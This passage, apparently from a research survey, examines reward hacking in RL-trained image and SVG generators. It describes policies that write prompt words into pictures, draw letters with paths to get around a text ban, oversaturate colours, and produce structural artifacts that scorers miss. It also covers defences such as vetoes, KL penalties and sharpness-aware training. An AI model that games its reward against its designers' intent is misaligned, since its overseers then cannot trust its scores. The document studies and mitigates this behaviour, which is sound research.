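Even a careful person would have to say that two one-pixel images look the same, so replacing the image scorer with a stronger one would not have solved the problem of the tiny canvas.

Faults in the code around the perception model are usually easier to fix permanently. Once the original image sets the resolution, the policy can't change it with any SVG it writes. The length term is harder to fix because the designer has to balance it against the other terms. Faults in the perception model itself are harder still, because nobody can list all the pictures it overrates.

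Using the renderer in an unexpected way isn't always an exploit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* that their policy often drew shapes far beyond the viewBox, and the renderer cut off the rest. For example, it drew a whole elephant when only part of it fitted in the frame. The resulting pictures were neatly cropped and deserved their reward.

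### Letters without a text element

The fix for the printed prompt is odd because it changes the surrounding code to deal with a fault in perception. CLIP still gives a high score to a picture with the prompt written on it, and the fix only removes the policy's easiest way to write it there.

A generator can still write without text elements, because an SVG path can draw any outline, including a letter's. Chen and colleagues were stricter than Rodriguez and colleagues, and gave zero reward to any file that contained one of SVG's three text tags. This trains the policy to avoid text elements, whereas stripping them only makes them useless. But the ban didn't cover paths, which remained among the most common elements throughout training.

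The policy learned to draw under this ban. Chen and colleagues wrote a checker that reads shapes and positions directly from the code, so text in the picture can't influence it. The checker passed 72% of the trained model's drawings and 41% of the baseline's. The test covered only simple arrangements, such as a purple square to the left of a blue circle, so it can't rule out lettering in more complicated pictures.

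A policy might learn to draw letters with paths. DDPO's turtles and the "peas" and "corn" pictures show that lettering can appear without any text command. Models of this size can also draw the shapes. The image-copying policy that Rodriguez and colleagues trained reproduced letters from a font collection fairly accurately, although it had not trained on that collection. But copying a letter from an image is easier than drawing one from memory, and each letter needs its own list of coordinates, while a text element prints a whole word at once. Stripping text elements therefore probably delays the exploit and makes it rarer, but does not remove the incentive.

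An experiment by Ran and colleagues shows how strong that incentive can be even when the reward explicitly penalises text. Their scorer is a vision-language model that sees the rendered picture and grades it against a checklist written for each prompt. It makes no difference to such a judge whether letters come from text elements or from paths. One version of the checklist had five items with weights of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a sixth item that penalised readable hints about the prompt:

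$$R=\frac{5s_1+5s_2+5s_3+5s_4+4s_5-2t}{24}$$

The grades $s_1$ to $s_5$ and the text grade $t$ all run from 0 to 1. During training, the policy wrote more and more prompt words into its drawings despite the penalty for text. The weights help explain why. A perfectly legible label lowers the reward by at most 2/24, or 0.083. The first two grades measure whether a viewer can understand the meaning and make out the main parts. If the label raises each of them by 0.2, it offsets the penalty, and if it raises them by 0.3, the policy gains a net 0.042.

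A separate judge with a general checklist scored the resulting pictures 0.536, compared with 0.693 for pictures from a policy trained with the standard checklist and 0.432 for those from the untrained model. Training had still raised the score, but by less than half as much as training with the standard checklist did.

Ran and colleagues attribute the relapse to the narrower checklist, which concentrated on structure and left out style, but the wording may matter at least as much. Under the standard checklist, the judge checks whether the concept is understandable "without relying on readable text labels". Under the narrower one, it checks only whether a viewer can understand the meaning by looking at the image, and a written label does help with that. If this is what happened, the judge applied the criterion correctly and the criterion itself was wrong. The standard checklist has no separate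 text penalty, yet Ran and colleagues had not observed the behaviour with it. Giving writing no credit seems to work better than rewarding it under one item and deducting a smaller amount under another.

A designer could also run text recognition on the rendered picture and reject it if any text is legible. That would catch letters however the policy draws them, but it adds another perception model to exploit. "Sixx ttutttas" suggests that a policy could learn to draw lettering that the text recogniser misses but that still raises the main scorer's reward.

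None of these bans suits tasks where text belongs in the output, such as headings on a web page or axis labels on a chart. For these tasks, the reward has to check that the right words are in the right places. Some image generators train on a text-recognition reward because users want readable signs and posters, but that reward covers only part of what people want from a picture. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) observed that optimising for text recognition made the pictures slightly less attractive.

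## An image generator trained on a preference scorer, an object detector and both

A designer can ban text in a picture because it is easy to define, but it is harder to write a rule against failures such as garish colour or a tennis racket bent into an impossible shape. Hong and colleagues studied these harder cases by training the same generator on several frozen scorers in turn, which makes it easier to trace a change in the pictures to a particular reward.

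Their policy was Janus-Pro, which produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces a sentence. They trained versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. One run used HPS as the reward, and another used Grounding DINO, the object detector. A third used ORM, a multimodal language model that an earlier team had fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. A fourth combined HPS and Grounding DINO.

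Each run also logged scores that it did not train on. These included the other runs' rewards, PickScore, the LAION aesthetic score and three scorers built on multimodal language models. Of those three, DeQA rates image quality, VQAScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward does both.

### What each reward produced

Each run mostly raised its own reward and the scores most like it. At 1B, the HPS run raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores. The Grounding DINO and ORM runs raised their own rewards but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. No reward consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward.

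PickScore stayed flat. It is so similar to HPS that it should have risen too if HPS training had made the pictures more appealing in general. The aesthetic score did rise, but it is computed without the prompt and may simply reward the same vivid colours as HPS.

The generated images fit this reading. HPS training first produced vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, then oversaturated, unrealistic images that showed the requested objects less accurately. The HPS run was also unstable, and Hong and colleagues plot only its first 1,200 steps at 1B because its metrics began to collapse shortly afterwards.

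Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. A background does not raise a detector's score, and clutter can only make the objects harder to find. The run with both rewards improved more steadily and moderately than the others, but it still favoured HPS and produced oversaturated pictures.

Training on a detector can nevertheless teach a real skill. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that the Flow-GRPO team had trained on detector checks. On prompts such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the untrained model got the objects and their arrangement right in 16% of pictures, and the trained model did so in 94%. These results were scored with the same detector that supplied the reward, but the improvement is far too large to come only from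 detector errors. On 31 of these prompts, the untrained model had failed in all 32 attempts, and the trained model succeeded 93% of the time.

### Flaws that the scorers miss

Hong and colleagues found structural flaws, which they call artifacts, in pictures produced under every reward they tried, including the combination. The flaws included distorted rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

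To test whether scorers notice such flaws, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair shared a prompt, and people had judged one free of artifacts and the other not. A scorer earns 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the flawed one higher. Its accuracy is its average points per pair.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean picture higher | Flawed picture higher | Tie |
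|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

MANIQA is another network that rates image quality, and ArtifactReward is the scorer that Hong and colleagues built for this purpose.

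A scorer that guessed at random, or gave both pictures in every pair the same score, would have an accuracy of 0.5. With 202 pairs, random guessing would yield 101 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA were more than two standard deviations below chance, so they tended to rate the flawed picture higher, perhaps because the flawed pictures were busier or more colourful.

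HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracies but fail in different ways. Grounding DINO scored both images the same in 143 pairs, since a chair with a twisted leg is still detectable as a chair. On the 59 pairs where its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time, close to ArtifactReward's 81% on its own untied pairs. HPS never tied and was wrong almost half the time. In training, a tie doesn't push the policy away from the flaw, while a wrong ranking pushes the policy towards it.

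In one pair of pictures, the prompt describes rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair. HPS scored the clean picture 0.3293 and the flawed one 0.3362, while Grounding DINO scored both 0.4 and ORM scored both 1.0. If the reward is the sum of the HPS and Grounding DINO scores, the flawed picture gets the higher reward because its HPS score is higher and the detector scores are tied. This is one reason combining scorers helps only partly.

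The test shows that the scorers overlook flaws, but it doesn't show that training made flaws more common. ArtifactReward's score didn't rise meaningfully in any run trained without it, so the policies at least did not learn to avoid flaws. Hong and colleagues make the stronger claim that the flaws are a loophole the policies exploit. How well that claim fits seems to depend on the model's size.

### A small model improves and a larger one gets worse

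Hong and colleagues also evaluated the trained policies on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, which played no part in training, grades each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The overall score weights these grades 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

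| Reward in training | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Overall, 1B | Overall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.329 | 0.469 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.370 | 0.485 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.379 | 0.516 |

At 7B, HPS training is a clear case of reward hacking. GPT-4o's grades for realism and consistency fell, with consistency dropping from 0.434 to 0.416. Only the aesthetic grade rose, from 0.553 to 0.653. At 1B, however, the same reward raised all three grades, and every other reward raised realism too.

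A likely explanation is that the untrained 1B model made such poor pictures that even a crude scorer could train it to make better ones, while the 7B model started much better, so HPS had fewer real improvements to reward. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation. When training stopped may also matter, because the metrics of the 1B run on HPS collapsed soon after step 1,200, and the version that GPT-4o graded presumably came from before the collapse.

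LLM4LLM, a benchmark that uses two fine-tuned language models as judges, shows the same pattern more weakly. Its perception score covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics. HPS training raised this score from 0.406 to 0.424 for the 1B model, but Hong and colleagues report that it fell from 0.439 to 0.436 for the 7B model.

Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave a better overall WISE score than either reward alone at both sizes. Each scorer probably limits the other's worst habit, since a policy that chases colour at the expense of the objects loses detector reward. But neither reliably penalises a malformed object. On the faithfulness measure of EvalAlign, which concerns whether the content of a picture is plausible, the combined run at 1B scored 0.784, compared with 0.783 for Grounding DINO alone and 0.764 for the untrained model. (At 7B, the published figures for the combined run and for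 Grounding DINO alone are identical to four decimals, both with and without ArtifactReward, which may be a copying error.)

The judges in these comparisons are all models. People labelled the 202 pairs, but they did not rate the trained policies' pictures.

### A scorer made from a question

ArtifactReward is a frozen multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted to check images for artifacts. Hong and colleagues started with the question "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" and used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording.

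The search for a better question, called automatic prompt optimization, runs in rounds. In each round, it collects the pictures that a candidate question gets wrong. A language model reads samples of these errors, describes what is wrong with the question, and writes revised versions. The search then scores every candidate and keeps the best few for the next round. For a picture with label $y$, which is 1 if the picture is flawed and 0 if it is clean, the score is

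$$y\log p_{\text{yes}}+(1-y)\log(1-p_{\text{yes}})$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability that the model answers "yes". A confident wrong answer therefore costs far more than a hesitant one. One resulting question tells the model to look at lighting, object placement and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles and intentional surreal elements.

The reward is the probability of "no", as a share of the total for both answers:

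$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

For the shoes and the chair, the clean picture got 0.75 and the flawed one 0.27.

Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward as an extra reward. The table gives GPT-4o's grades without it and with it.

| Main reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 1B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
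| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.676 → 0.588 |

Realism rose in all eight comparisons. The 7B model trained on HPS, which had become less realistic than the untrained model, ended up well above it.

GPT-4o's aesthetic grade fell by 0.065 to 0.088 wherever the reward included HPS, and otherwise changed little or rose. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o and HPS both give higher scores to images with exaggerated colour, so a judge not used in training can still reward one of the faults.

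The gain is smaller on broader measures. For the 7B model trained on both HPS and Grounding DINO, ArtifactReward raised the overall WISE score only from 0.516 to 0.523, because the drop in the aesthetic grade cancelled more than half the benefit from realism. The total LLM4LLM score hardly changed.

ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 may also be somewhat inflated. Hong and colleagues do not make clear whether the pictures used to refine the question were separate from the 202 test pairs. If the two sets overlapped, the question was partly fitted to the test data.

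A policy can also exploit ArtifactReward, since it is a frozen scorer too. It ranked the flawed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and its instruction to ignore intentional surrealism might make it miss a flaw that looks deliberate. GPT-4o's realism grades rose along with ArtifactReward's scores, so these runs show no sign of such an exploit, but nobody searched for flawed pictures that ArtifactReward scores highly.

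*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how to use such a checker. The paper shares its senior author with the ArtifactReward work. The team trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, on preference scorers combined with other rewards. In 205 failures of their best early version, they found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for an illustration. To detect both, they wrote questions for a frozen multimodal language model to answer.

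They tried two ways of using the answers. The first gave a picture extra reward for passing the checks. The second was a veto on the preference reward:

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the preference score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and $v$ is 1 if a check finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. An above-average picture that contains an exploit loses its preference reward, while a picture without one gets no extra reward for passing the checks. Ban and colleagues argue that this keeps the checks from becoming another reward to maximise.

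When Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the results with pictures from the untrained model, the veto version had a win rate of 63.5% and the version with extra reward 52.6%. With PickScore as the preference scorer, the win rates were 57.1% and 41.9%. The same recipe without any checks reached 64.2% with the first scorer and 58.1% with PickScore, so the veto didn't improve the pictures overall. However, more of its wins were due to clean text and faithfulness to the prompt. Each figure comes from a single training run.

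### What a KL penalty can and cannot protect

A more common safeguard is the KL penalty. The formula for the ideal penalised policy shows why it can't solve the problem of structural flaws. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use that formula to compare two pictures. If $x_1$ is the flawed version of a picture and $x_2$ the clean one, then

$$\frac{\pi^\star(x_1)}{\pi^\star(x_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\,e^{(R(x_1)-R(x_2))/\beta}$$

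When Grounding DINO gives the flawed and clean versions the same score, the exponential is 1, and the ratio of flawed to clean images stays what it was before training, whatever the value of $\beta$. With the HPS scores for the shoes and the chair, and $\beta=0.01$, the odds of the flawed version double. A penalty can keep new exploits from spreading, but it doesn't reduce a flaw that the starting model already produces often.

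The best-known evidence that a penalty limits new exploits comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran Flow-GRPO on three rewards, each with and without the penalty. They measured quality with DeQA on a separate set of prompts, where the untrained model scored 4.07.

| Reward | Score on the training task, no KL | With KL | DeQA, no KL | With KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector checks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
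| Text recognition | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

The penalty protected quality most under the detector reward. With PickScore, quality held up even without a penalty, but pictures made from different starting noise became nearly identical. The penalty prevented this. Liu and colleagues conclude that a penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, contrary to the findings that Black and colleagues cited. They still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

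Zhang and Liu looked more closely at the two detector-trained models this team released. The model trained without the penalty gave every picture the same pale background. Its success rate fell by more than 0.1 on 10 of 553 prompts, while the penalised model's fell by that much on only one. For "a white sandwich", the untrained model succeeded 28% of the time, the unpenalised model 3% and the penalised model 84%.

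The penalty also prevented some changes that the detector would have rewarded. Given "a purple bear", the untrained and penalised models draw a purple toy, which the detector classes as a teddy bear and marks wrong. The unpenalised model draws an animal and passes every time. Even with the penalty, pictures for the same prompt became more alike, and the average distance between their DINOv2 features fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Part of that fall is harmless, because wrong pictures vary more than right ones and drawing fewer of them reduces variety.

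Other teams found the penalty less helpful:

- In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025), removing the penalty raised a benchmark score from 0.62 to 0.73, though training became more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.
- *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that adding a penalty to Flow-GRPO lowered both the reward and visual quality. A large coefficient restricted learning, and a small one failed to prevent hacking.
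- *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that a stronger penalty preserved more diversity but reduced the gains in prompt-following and human preference scores. The best strength differed between training methods.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, tested whether a stronger KL penalty restores quality. They trained the generator Z-Image on four rewards and raised the KL coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.01. The DeQA quality score fell under all four rewards, most sharply under HPSv2.1, from 4.05 to 3.38. The training reward fell in three of the four. Prompt-following improved clearly under two rewards and fell slightly under the other two.

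The starting model may explain why these results differ so much from those of Liu and colleagues. Image generators normally run with *guidance*, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt at every step. Zheng and colleagues trained without it. Unguided Z-Image scores only 3.02 on DeQA, compared with 3.92 with strong guidance and 4.07 for the starting model in the Flow-GRPO experiments. A penalty that keeps the policy close to unguided Z-Image therefore pulls it towards poor pictures.

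Zheng and colleagues themselves stress that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. In Flow-GRPO, each step of generation adds random noise of a fixed size, so the KL divergence for a step is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{\|\bar x_\theta-\bar x_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}$$

where $\bar x_\theta$ and $\bar x_{\text{ref}}$ are the average next states under the policy and the starting model, and the denominator is twice the variance of the noise. A change that sharpens the picture costs as much as an equally large change that ruins it. Their alternative adds a term that moves the policy in the direction guidance would have taken it. DeQA then reached at least 4.33 under every reward, with training rewards close to those of the standard runs.

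The KL penalty also slows training. In *GRPO-Guard*, a coefficient of 0.04 substantially slowed Flow-GRPO on text rendering. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by making an output more likely. *GRPO-Guard* found that in Flow-GRPO this limit never took effect for outputs with above-average scores, which left overconfident updates towards them unchecked. Correcting the limit made training faster and more stable, with or without a KL penalty. People compared 100 pairs of pictures on each of two tasks, all from models trained without the penalty, and clearly favoured the corrected version for image quality.

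He and colleagues try to reduce the penalty's drawbacks by applying it only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious. For each picture, they calculate the share of other pictures in the batch that it beats on the training reward, then subtract the average share it beats on two other scorers. A large difference suggests that the picture's training reward is too high. They report that penalising the most suspicious pictures, about 10% of them, is enough to prevent reward hacking. They also update the reference model periodically so that the penalty doesn't tie an improved policy to an outdated one.

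This method did less well when Zheng and colleagues tried it on Z-Image. Under the detector reward, it reached 0.758, compared with 0.938 for the standard penalty. Under PickScore, its DeQA was also lower, at 2.47 compared with 3.71. It may have particular trouble with structural flaws, because it uses ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score to detect suspicious rewards. In the test by Hong and colleagues, the flawed picture got the higher aesthetic score in 118 of 202 pairs.

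## Fine-tuning through the scorer's own gradients

Hong and colleagues trained their generators on scores alone. Training on the reward gradient is much faster, but it gives the generator the same information an attacker would use to fool the scorer.

### Backpropagation through the sampler

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, called their version of this method DRaFT. If $x_0$ is the finished picture, $\theta$ the generator's weights and $r$ the scorer, the chain rule gives

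$$\nabla_\theta r=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}r$$

The last factor is the reward gradient, and the factor in brackets describes how each weight affects each pixel. Their policy, Stable Diffusion 1.4, used the same weights in all 50 denoising steps, so the full calculation runs backwards through the scorer, the decoder and every denoising step.

Backpropagating through every sampling step produced very large gradients, which made training less effective. Clark and colleagues got better results by backpropagating through only the last step. The HPSv2 score (times 100) rose from 26.95 to 30.33 with all steps and to 34.67 with the last step alone. The trained weights are still used in every step, so the whole image changes, not just its final details. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image, removes it, and combines the gradients from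 several repeats. It reached 35.36.

Other methods mostly differ in how they get the gradient back to the earlier steps. *ReFL*, which came slightly before DRaFT, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished picture in one step and scores that prediction. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) treats such choices as settings of one general method. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) takes reward gradients only at finished pictures and trains the earlier steps by regression.

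Clark and colleagues also trained on the LAION aesthetic score, using 45 animal names as prompts. They report raising the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, the method that produced the turtle pictures using only the scorer's output. The pictures improved at first, but the policy eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so the same image scores highest for every animal.

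*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that this collapse is the optimum of unrestricted training. An average score can't exceed the highest score, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the top-scoring image for each prompt. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy learns, so it also covers score-only training. Even with a perfect scorer, the policy would collapse to one image per prompt, though that image would be excellent.

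Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training. Even at a dropout rate of 95%, the pictures became alike. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs* explains that this happens because averaging over the random switches produces another fixed reward with its own top-scoring image. Adding a reward for differences between pictures increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

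In one study, the most effective remedy against overfitting to the scorer was to scale down the weight changes after training, for example to 75% of their size. When the researchers trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore, this worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. Some newer methods, such as VGG-Flow, instead build closeness to the starting model into the training target, according to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026).

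### The same direction as an adversarial attack

Write $g$ for the reward gradient at a picture $x$. The simplest adversarial attack on the scorer takes a step of length $\rho$ along it:

$$x' = x+\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

DRaFT calculates the same $g$ but uses it to change the weights. If $J$ stands for $\partial x_0/\partial\theta$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a plain gradient step changes the weights by $\eta J^\top g$. If the policy then draws the picture again from the same noise, the picture changes by approximately

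$$\Delta x\approx\eta\,JJ^\top g$$

and its score by $g\cdot\Delta x\approx\eta\|J^\top g\|^2$, which is never negative. The update therefore moves the picture in the attack's direction, as far as a change in the generator's weights can do so. (Practical optimisers rescale the step, which alters the direction somewhat.)

A training step changes weights that the generator uses for every prompt, whereas an attack changes only one image. For another prompt, with its own matrix $J'$, the same step changes the picture by about $\eta J'J^\top g$. A pixel pattern that fools the scorer on only one picture is hard to learn because updates from other pictures will probably cancel it, but a pattern that raises the score on most pictures accumulates. Attackers also usually keep the change too small to notice, while training has no such limit unless the designer adds one.

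The pictures from DRaFT fit this account. Clark and colleagues trained one policy only on the 45 animals, and it applied the learned style to other subjects. In a larger run that combined HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score, the policy sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. With the CLIP score as the reward, pictures for "a raccoon washing dishes" scored higher and higher while their quality declined.

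They also trained a generator to fool a classifier. The prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward was high when ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled the picture "cat". The generator kept the animals' shapes mostly unchanged but gave them cat-like textures. An attack on the pixels could have got the same label by adding faint noise. The generator instead made changes that anyone can see, probably because textures are easier for it to produce consistently.

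### Measuring how sharp the reward is

If reward hacking resembles an adversarial attack, a defence against attacks might reduce it. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, start from the idea that a scorer is least reliable where a tiny change to the picture alters the score a lot. They define *sharpness* as the average drop in reward under the worst change of length less than $\rho$:

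$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\right]$$

Finding the exact minimum would take a search for every picture, so they take a single step against the reward gradient:

$$S\approx\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[r(x)-r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right]$$

For small $\rho$, this is roughly $\rho$ times the average length of the gradient. Suppose one picture scores 33 with a gradient of length 300, and another scores 32 with a gradient of length 50. With $\rho=0.01$, the first score drops by about 3, to 30, and the second by about 0.5, to 31.5. A designer who ranks the pictures by these lower scores would prefer the second.

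Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2 and tracked the reward's sharpness throughout the run, along with scores from two scorers they did not train on. Both held-out scores tended to be lower when the reward was sharper, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward.

### Training on the flattened reward

Their method, RSA-FT, leaves the scorer frozen and trains the policy on the score after a worst-case change. Each update has five steps:

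1. Generate a picture from a prompt and random noise, and score it.
2. Calculate the reward gradient for the pixels, and set the image shift to $\delta=-\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Calculate the gradient for the generator's weights, and set the weight shift to $\epsilon_\theta=-\rho_w\nabla_\theta r/\|\nabla_\theta r\|$.
4. Generate the picture again with the weights $\theta+\epsilon_\theta$, add $\delta$ to it, and score the result.
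5. Calculate how that second score depends on the weights, and apply the update to the original $\theta$.

A short expansion shows what the image shift does. For small $\rho$,

$$\nabla r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\approx\nabla\big(r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|\big)$$

so the policy in effect pays a penalty for steepness. The weight shift does the same for the generator's weights. It comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that other researchers developed to help ordinary networks generalise. The second evaluation adds computing time to every update.

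Kim and Sim added the method to four kinds of reward-gradient training, all with HPSv2 as the reward. AlignProp is a form of DRaFT that backpropagates through a random number of steps. DRTune calculates gradients at only a tenth of the steps and, like ReFL, scores a prediction of the finished image. The table gives average scores with and without the method on DrawBench, a standard set of prompts.

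| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 → 31.16 | 21.34 → 21.52 | 0.477 → 0.540 |

Plain DRaFT-LV training raised HPS by 1.57 over the untrained model but lowered PickScore by 0.06. With RSA-FT, HPS rose by 2.65 and PickScore by 0.10. These PickScore differences are tiny. By the logistic formula that preference scorers typically use, a gap of −0.06 means people would choose the trained model's picture about 48.5% of the time, and a gap of +0.10 means about 52.5%. Kim and Sim describe the plain DRaFT-LV and AlignProp runs as mild reward hacking, but ImageReward rose in both, so on DrawBench only PickScore supports that description.

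Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures from ReFL and DRTune with and without RSA-FT, using two larger generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Across the four comparisons, people preferred the RSA-FT version for visual quality 57% to 65% of the time, and for how well it matched the prompt 57% to 68% of the time. Kim and Sim treat this as supporting evidence and say the study is too small for definite conclusions. The study also left out the cases that looked most like reward hacking, DRaFT-LV and AlignProp, whose PickScore had slipped, and it didn't compare trained models with untrained ones.

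### Does flattening reduce hacking?

The correlations are weak evidence that sharpness causes bad pictures. They come from checkpoints of one kind of training run, and any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate. Sharpness might rise because the pictures are moving away from those the scorer learned from, and the same movement might lower PickScore. Kim and Sim also chose the one-step measure partly because it correlated best with the held-out scores, which somewhat inflates the published correlations.

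The RSA-FT runs are better evidence, since they differ from the plain runs only in the shifts. But they also reached a higher HPS in every comparison. A method that only kept the policy from producing overrated images should lower the training reward or leave it unchanged. RSA-FT may partly work by making training more efficient, which would raise the other scores wherever training on HPS could still improve the images. Plain ReFL, for instance, beats DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT on all three scores.

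Comparing runs at the same HPS would help separate the two explanations, but the table allows only a rough comparison. AlignProp with RSA-FT has a lower HPS than plain DRTune but a higher PickScore, which favours the hacking explanation. Its ImageReward is also lower, which does not support that explanation. A run with random shifts of the same size would also help by showing whether the worst-case direction matters, but Kim and Sim leave random smoothing to future work.

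Kim and Sim report that the image shift and the weight shift each improve all the scores, but in their supplementary experiments that holds for only three of the training methods. With DRTune, each shift alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, and the two together brought it to 21.92. RSA-FT also didn't always keep the policy closer to the starting model. Kim and Sim measured the distance between pictures from the trained and untrained models with FID, which compares two sets of images by their features. RSA-FT reduced the distance from 76 to 49 for ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

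The size of the image shift is also puzzling. They chose $\rho=0.01$ after comparing three sizes on the test prompts. If $\rho$ is the length of the whole shift, as in the formula, then spreading it evenly over the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 image changes each value by about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hundreds of times smaller than one step of 8-bit colour. Either HPSv2's score changes extremely sharply between nearly identical images, or the code measures the shift in different units.

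The evaluating scorers also resemble the training scorer. HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned from the same model, OpenCLIP-H, so they may share its faults. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore, HPSv2 rose about a quarter as much as when they trained on HPSv2 itself. Some of that rise may be real improvement, and some may come from a bias common to both scorers. A fall in PickScore during HPS training is therefore a fairly good warning sign, but a rise is only weak evidence that people would like the pictures more. ImageReward builds on BLIP and is more independent, and its correlation with sharpness was the weaker of the two.

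Even if the argument is right, it covers only errors that a tiny change to the picture would undo. A scorer that gives high scores to lurid colours will still do so after every pixel has changed slightly, and a prompt painted across the picture stays legible. With such errors, the score can stay about equally high across a wide range of similar pictures, so smoothing the scorer does not remove them. The designer needs a scorer that rates the pictures differently.

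### Is score-only training safer?

Hong and colleagues cite *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) for the hypothesis that gradient access makes reward hacking more likely. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) also lists a higher risk of hacking among the drawbacks of reward gradients, but does not test it.

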